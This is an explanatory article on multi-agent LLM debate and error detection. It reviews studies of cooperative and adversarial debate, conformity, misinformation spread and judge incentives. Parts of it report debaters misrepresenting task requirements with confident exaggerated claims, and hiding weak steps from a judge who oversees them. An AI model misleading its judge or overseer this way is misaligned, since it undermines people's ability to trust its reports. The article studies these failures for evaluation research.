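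On a collection of human preferences between chatbots, Gao and colleagues' method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best alternative needed about 1,100. A plain random sample of about 385 labels gives a 95% interval of that width, but only if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance. With Gao and colleagues' method, the researcher can look at the results after every label and stop at any time.

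The sample used to measure a judge's error rates has to come from the agents and tasks being evaluated. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these rates can depend on the logs the judge reads, so rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. The paper recommends checking a random sample of the new agent's output.

Reviewers who look only at conflicts will never see silent errors, whether shared or unmentioned. To estimate the rate of each kind, they need to take one sample of the claims that agents agree on and another of the claims that only one agent makes. The first sample can show whether the agreed claims are reliable enough to use without further checks, though neither sample will identify the false claims outside it.

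## What debate adds and what it loses

Researchers use "debate" for two procedures. In cooperative debate, agents read one another's answers and may revise their own. Du and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023 and reported that it made language models more accurate. In adversarial debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two agents argue against each other before a judge. *Elenchus* (2026) describes the purpose of adversarial debate as making the right answer easier to identify than to produce.

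Agents in a cooperative debate object only when they disagree. In an adversarial debate, one agent has to object even to an answer that both would have given on their own. Adversarial debate could therefore expose errors that a comparison of separate answers misses.

### How cooperative debate works

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, follow Du and colleagues' procedure:

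1. Each agent answers the question separately and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent then receives its own answer and those of the others. If the answers are too long, a model summarizes them first.
3. The instructions tell the agent to treat the others' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three.
5. The most common answer in the last round wins.

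Suppose agent A has recorded 72 as the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8, and agent B has recorded 96. Debate shows both agents the conflict. A may check 96 and correct its mistake, but B may instead give up the right answer and accept 72. Either way, they now agree, so their latest answers no longer show that one of them made a mistake.

If both agents started with the answer 72, each reads a second argument for it, and nothing in the exchange gives them a reason to doubt that answer.

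If B has never worked out the number, debate may lead it to check A's 72 and find a mistake that comparing their separate records could not have revealed. But B may instead accept the 72 and use it, which turns an unmentioned error into a shared one.

### Why agreement can strengthen a mistake

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), developed a theory of what happens when most agents begin with the same wrong answer, which they call a shared misconception. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, restate it. The theory assumes that a model's answer depends on an unobserved concept, θ, which we can think of as a way of understanding the problem. The probability that an agent gives a particular new answer is proportional to

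Σ over θ of P(new answer | θ) × P(question | θ) × P(θ) × Π P(answer of agent j | θ).

P(θ) is the agent's prior belief in that understanding. The product at the end covers the answers the agent has read, and it gives more weight to any understanding that would explain them.

Suppose B is 80% confident that the answer is 96 and gives the remaining 20% to 72. Its odds against 72 then start at 4 to 1. B treats each 72 it reads as three times as likely if 72 is right as if 96 is right, so each one divides those odds by three.

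| Other agents that say 72 | B's probability for 72 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 87% |

This would be sensible if the other agents had worked independently. But if all three misread the problem in the same way, the second and third add no evidence, and B should stay at 43%. The formula still multiplies in every answer, so a wrong idea gains influence as more agents hold it. B's own prior is also likely to favor 72 if B shares the misconception.

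Estornell and Liu show that models that are similar, or that give similar answers, can converge on the majority opinion when they debate. The wording of a question can contribute to this. Agents in a debate usually all receive the same question, and Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that models are less accurate when a question presupposes a false answer.

### Whether talking beats voting

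A cooperative debate ends in a vote, and a vote among agents that answer separately already tends to beat a single agent. Researchers therefore have to compare the debate's final vote with a vote on separate answers to measure what the discussion adds. According to He and colleagues, Choi and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 and found no significant difference in accuracy.

Choi and colleagues also explain this theoretically. If similar agents exchange information equally, their beliefs form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Individual agents may switch to or from the correct answer, but debate does not change their expected accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with another theory from 2025, in which debate converges on the truth if it begins with a correct answer. Both results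 can hold because they rest on different assumptions about the agents.

In *M3MAD-Bench*, which covers 13 sets of questions, Li and colleagues compared a debate among three agents with a vote among five separate answers. On text-only questions, debate was more accurate with four of the five models, but by at most 1.3 points on average, and 0.2 points less accurate with the fifth. Additional rounds helped little. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found no consistent advantage over simpler single-agent methods. In *ExComm*'s tests, debate was about one point better than a vote.

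Debate also takes more compute. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that debate among identical small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each agent revise its own work alone, and was no more accurate.

In Jin and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, debate averaged 77.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 70.6% for a vote with a similar budget. Debate was 0.8 points better than the vote with a second small model and 2.2 points worse with a third. Debate can therefore help a particular model considerably, but a developer would have to test whether it helps with their own model and task.

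Li and colleagues sorted 100 failed debates by hand according to why they failed. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up but was not chosen. In the other 18, either a correct agent gave in to the group or the discussion deteriorated through repetition or changes of format.

This sample contains only failures, so it can't show how many errors the debates corrected. It also doesn't show how many of the 65 groups began with the same wrong answer. If a group's agents began with different wrong answers and then converged, comparing their first answers would have revealed an error.

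### Switching from right to wrong

Wynn and colleagues tested groups of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini and smaller Llama and Mistral models. They asked the agents questions about common sense, general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) and school arithmetic, and took a vote before and after two rounds of debate. In 21 of 30 comparisons, the vote was less accurate after the debate. On the common-sense questions, it was less accurate for all ten groups.

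| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Three Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each result comes from 100 questions sampled five times, so changes of a point or two may be chance. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, hardly changed when it debated copies of itself. The large losses all came from groups with weaker models, and current models may resist bad arguments better.

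Across the debates, agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried telling the agents that they would earn a point for each correct answer and should maximize their total. This did not make switches from right to wrong significantly less common, and in many cases they became more common.

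Blocking harmful switches while allowing helpful ones is hard because, as Hu explains in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a switch is harmful exactly when the agent's first answer was right. A program that could recognize harmful switches could therefore also tell which first answers were right, and there would be little need for the debate.

Hu measured how well signals such as a model's stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activity predicted whether its first answer was right. Across six model families, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A filter that blocked about 95% of harmful switches also blocked most of the helpful ones. Altering the models' internal activity along the direction associated with being correct changed how often they switched, but harmful and helpful switches rose and fell together.

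The limit applies only to what the model itself reveals. If B switches from 96 to 72, a short program can still show that 96 was right.

### When most agents start out wrong

Hu also ran debates among 6 to 24 agents on multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, groups ended with the right answer in 71–100% of cases when most agents started right and in 0–32% when most started wrong, depending on the run. Adding agents made no difference, and groups that mixed different models did worse than their best member.

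*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers gave a false passage to zero, one, two or all three of the agents in a debate. None of the agents had instructions to deceive. The researchers compared each debate with an "exposure-matched baseline", a vote among three agents who answered separately, with the same number given the false passage.

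With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On questions of moral judgment, it was 7 to 12 points worse with all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded others who would have outvoted it without a debate. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better than the vote.

The two studies' results probably differ because the agents were wrong for different reasons. Becker and colleagues' models often answered correctly without the false passage, so another agent's argument could lead them back to the right answer. On Hu's hard questions, the mistakes came from the models themselves. Hu's agents also saw only how many others had chosen each answer, so they had no arguments that could correct them.

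A vote is also easy to beat when most of the voters have read a false passage. When all three agents had read it, their accuracy after debate was still 16 to 45 points lower than that of a single agent that hadn't. On questions about pronoun reference, however, Llama did worse in debate than in the vote even when most agents were misinformed.

Becker and colleagues found no sign that the misinformed agents were especially persuasive. When two agents disagreed, the second was no more likely to adopt a misinformed agent's answer than an uninformed agent's. Misinformed agents disagreed with the others more often, which gave their answers more chances to spread. Speaking order also mattered, as other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

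### Giving the agents something new

The more successful versions of debate give agents information they would not get from one another's opinions. Becker and colleagues added one sentence to the agents' instructions, warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all the agents had read a false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the agents voted on the answer. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

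A verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy. By then, the agents had already stated their solutions.

Jin and colleagues' method, R2-MAD, gives agents a memory of past debates and their outcomes. When most agents agree, the method retrieves more varied cases, which may include ones where a similar majority was wrong. It also labels another agent's answer "high confidence" or "low confidence" according to how often that agent was right in similar situations.

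The researchers tested this on questions that most of the agents initially got wrong. With a small Qwen model, R2-MAD got 29.4% of the economics questions right, compared with 17.7% for ordinary debate. On the engineering questions, it got 27.1% right (42 of 155), compared with 17.4% (27 of 155). The confidence labels also reduced how often correct agents switched to a wrong answer on the engineering questions, from 41.0% to 25.5%.

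Despite these improvements, the groups still got more than 70% of such questions wrong. The method also requires knowing whether past debates reached the right answer, which the experiments determined from the benchmarks' answer keys. Tests or a verifier could supply this instead, but a memory with many wrong verdicts could reinforce a misconception.

Web searches can give debating agents new information without an answer key. In *MAD-Fact*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) split a long answer into single claims and had three agents with different roles debate each one, searching the web when needed. They compared the system with two fact-checking methods that use a single verifier and web search, scoring true and false claims separately on five sets of claims. MAD-Fact scored best in six of the ten comparisons, tied for best in two and lost two.

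One version of MAD-Fact ended the debate if all three agents agreed in the first round. Ning and colleagues found that stopping early sometimes made a shared mistake final. This version was slightly worse overall at recognizing true claims and about equally good at recognizing false ones, so the extra round of debate evidently fixed few shared mistakes.

### How adversarial debate works

Irving and colleagues' proposal takes a different approach to a shared error:

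1. Two debaters take opposing positions, for example that 72 is the right answer and that it is wrong.
2. They take turns making their case and attacking the other's.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a model, reads the arguments and decides who is right.
4. If developers use the debates for training, they reward the winner.

Two agents that both found 72 would normally have nothing to discuss. In adversarial debate, one of them has to look for a flaw, and it may notice that 96 is also a two-digit multiple of 24. The judge can confirm this with two short divisions, without solving the problem. The debater may also challenge an intermediate result that it would never have calculated itself. Debate can therefore, in principle, expose both shared and unmentioned errors.

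When a debate protocol tells an agent to disagree, the disagreement itself is uninformative. If separate agents record 72 and 96 for the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong. But an agent told to dispute 72 will do so whether or not 72 is right. Only the content of its objection can reveal an error, and the judge has to evaluate that content.

A debater can't point out a flaw it doesn't see. If both debaters are copies of a model that misunderstands the problem, rewarding objections may produce only irrelevant ones. Debate is also limited by what the judge can follow. An objection such as "96 is larger and also divisible by both" is easy to check, but some flaws emerge only from a long argument, and a debater may hide a weak step in an argument too complex for the judge. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a version meant to prevent this kind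 of concealment.

### What a reward for winning guarantees

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) analyze these incentives mathematically. A judge starts with some evidence about whether the answer is right, and each message adds to it according to how much more likely the debater would be to send it if the answer were right than if it were wrong. In logarithms,

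judge's final log-odds = initial log-odds + contribution of debater A + contribution of debater B.

Suppose the judge initially gives the answer a 60% chance of being right, which is odds of 3 to 2. If a debater is twice as likely to send a certain message when the answer is right as when it is wrong, the message raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the debater is equally likely to send it in either case, the judge should stay at 60%.

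Debaters who care only about winning have no inherent reason to send informative messages. Chen and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the messages give the judge no information and neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone. A perfect judge would then do exactly as well as without the debate, but a real judge may do worse by believing some of what it reads.

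This is a worst case, and other equilibria may be much better. In experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, and models tended to be more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. Chen and colleagues' proof is compatible with these results, since it shows only that a reward for winning doesn't guarantee them.

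A counterpart to the proof shows that if agents in a cooperative debate seek agreement, they may discard disagreements that would have changed the judge's verdict, and the judge then does worse than with the full discussion.

### Testing debate on error detection

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on RealMistake, a set of model-written answers in which other models look for mistakes. They compared three kinds of debate between two models: adversarial, cooperative, and their own method, ColMAD. In ColMAD, each debater adds evidence the other has missed and acknowledges the other's correct points. Each must also identify weaknesses in its own case and support its claims with quotations, which a program checks word for word. A judge then decides.

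The table shows F2 scores, averaged over ten runs, where 100 is perfect. F2 combines the share of mistakes found with the share of warnings that are correct, and gives more weight to the share of mistakes found. When a method needed a judge, the first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Models | Better model alone | Adversarial | Cooperative | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
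| Llama 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Adversarial debate did much worse than a single model with every pair of models, mainly because the judge missed many more mistakes. The debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and very confidently made exaggerated claims. More rounds of debate made the results worse. The results also depended heavily on which model was the judge. The same two models scored 62.1 with one as judge and 71.0 with the other.

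Adversarial methods did poorly in *M3MAD-Bench* too. Li and colleagues tested the method from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2024). Its creators designed it because a model that reviews its own work rarely has new ideas once it is confident. With all five models, the method scored lower on average on text-only questions than asking the model once. The gap ranged from 1.7 points with the larger Qwen model to 12.9 with the smaller one.

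For three of the four pairs of models, ColMAD beat the better model by 2.1 to 2.6 points, but it did 1.5 points worse than the better model when GPT-4o-mini was paired with the much weaker Mistral model. It beat cooperative debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points.

ColMAD skips the debate if the two models give the same initial verdict, so none of these gains come from correcting mistakes that both models make. At best, it would choose the right verdict every time they disagree. Chen and colleagues calculated that this would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and task. This percentage is the coverage described earlier.

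The adversarial version debated even the cases on which both models had agreed. Its score rose when the researchers made it skip those cases. So when a model was assigned to object to an agreed verdict, its objections seem to have misled the judge more often than they exposed a shared error. But this is only one experiment, with fairly old models that had not been trained to debate.

### When assigned objections are worth having

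Objections can introduce more errors than they correct, even if the debater often finds real flaws, because most of the claims that agents agree on are usually true. Suppose two agents agree on 100 claims, of which 10 are false, and a debater attacks all 100. It finds the flaw in 6 of the false claims, and the judge accepts these objections. The judge also accepts mistaken objections to 10% of the 90 true claims, so the debate corrects 6 errors and introduces 9.

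| True claims the judge wrongly rejects | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Share of accepted objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| 5% | 6 | 4.5 | 57% |
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| 20% | 6 | 18 | 25% |

The debate improves the records only if the judge wrongly rejects fewer than about 7% of the true claims. But 6 of the 24 claims the judge rejected (bottom row) are false, so checking those claims would still reveal errors two and a half times as fast as checking agreed claims at random.

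Developers could therefore use assigned objections to decide which agreed claims to check with a tool or a source, and change a claim only after checking it. This would be particularly useful because there are few other clues about which agreed claims are wrong. However, none of these experiments measured how often an assigned objection exposes an error that both agents would have made.

### Compare first answers before agents talk

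Cooperative debate can quickly remove the disagreements that comparison relies on. In the experiments reported in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), almost no disagreement remained after one round. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous. Substituting a verifier's vote corrected errors when done before the debate but had no effect afterwards.

For example, suppose three agents answer 72, 72 and 96, and the correct answer is 96. If a verifier that finds 96 replaces one of the agents that answered 72, 96 wins the vote two to one. But if the third agent first gives in during a debate, all three agents answer 72. The verifier still finds 96, but it loses two to one because no other agent votes for the correct answer.

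Developers should therefore save each agent's first answer and intermediate claims before any agent sees another's work. A program can compare these records and check any conflicts with a tool or against a source. The agents can still debate afterwards, using the results of those checks as well as one another's opinions.

Debate can also create conflicts, so the records are worth comparing again afterward. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that, on one set of 500 questions, the share without a majority answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2% after a round of ordinary debate. When agents had to give a specific basis for each claim, the share fell slightly, from 0.6% to 0.4%. Discussion may also bring out facts that only one agent knew, and these can contradict claims that no agent had questioned.

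The saved answers also show which agents changed their minds. If B answered 96 before the debate and 72 afterwards, its two answers conflict even though all the agents now agree. Hu's results suggest that B's confidence is a poor guide to whether the change was a mistake, but the conflict shows a person or program where to check.
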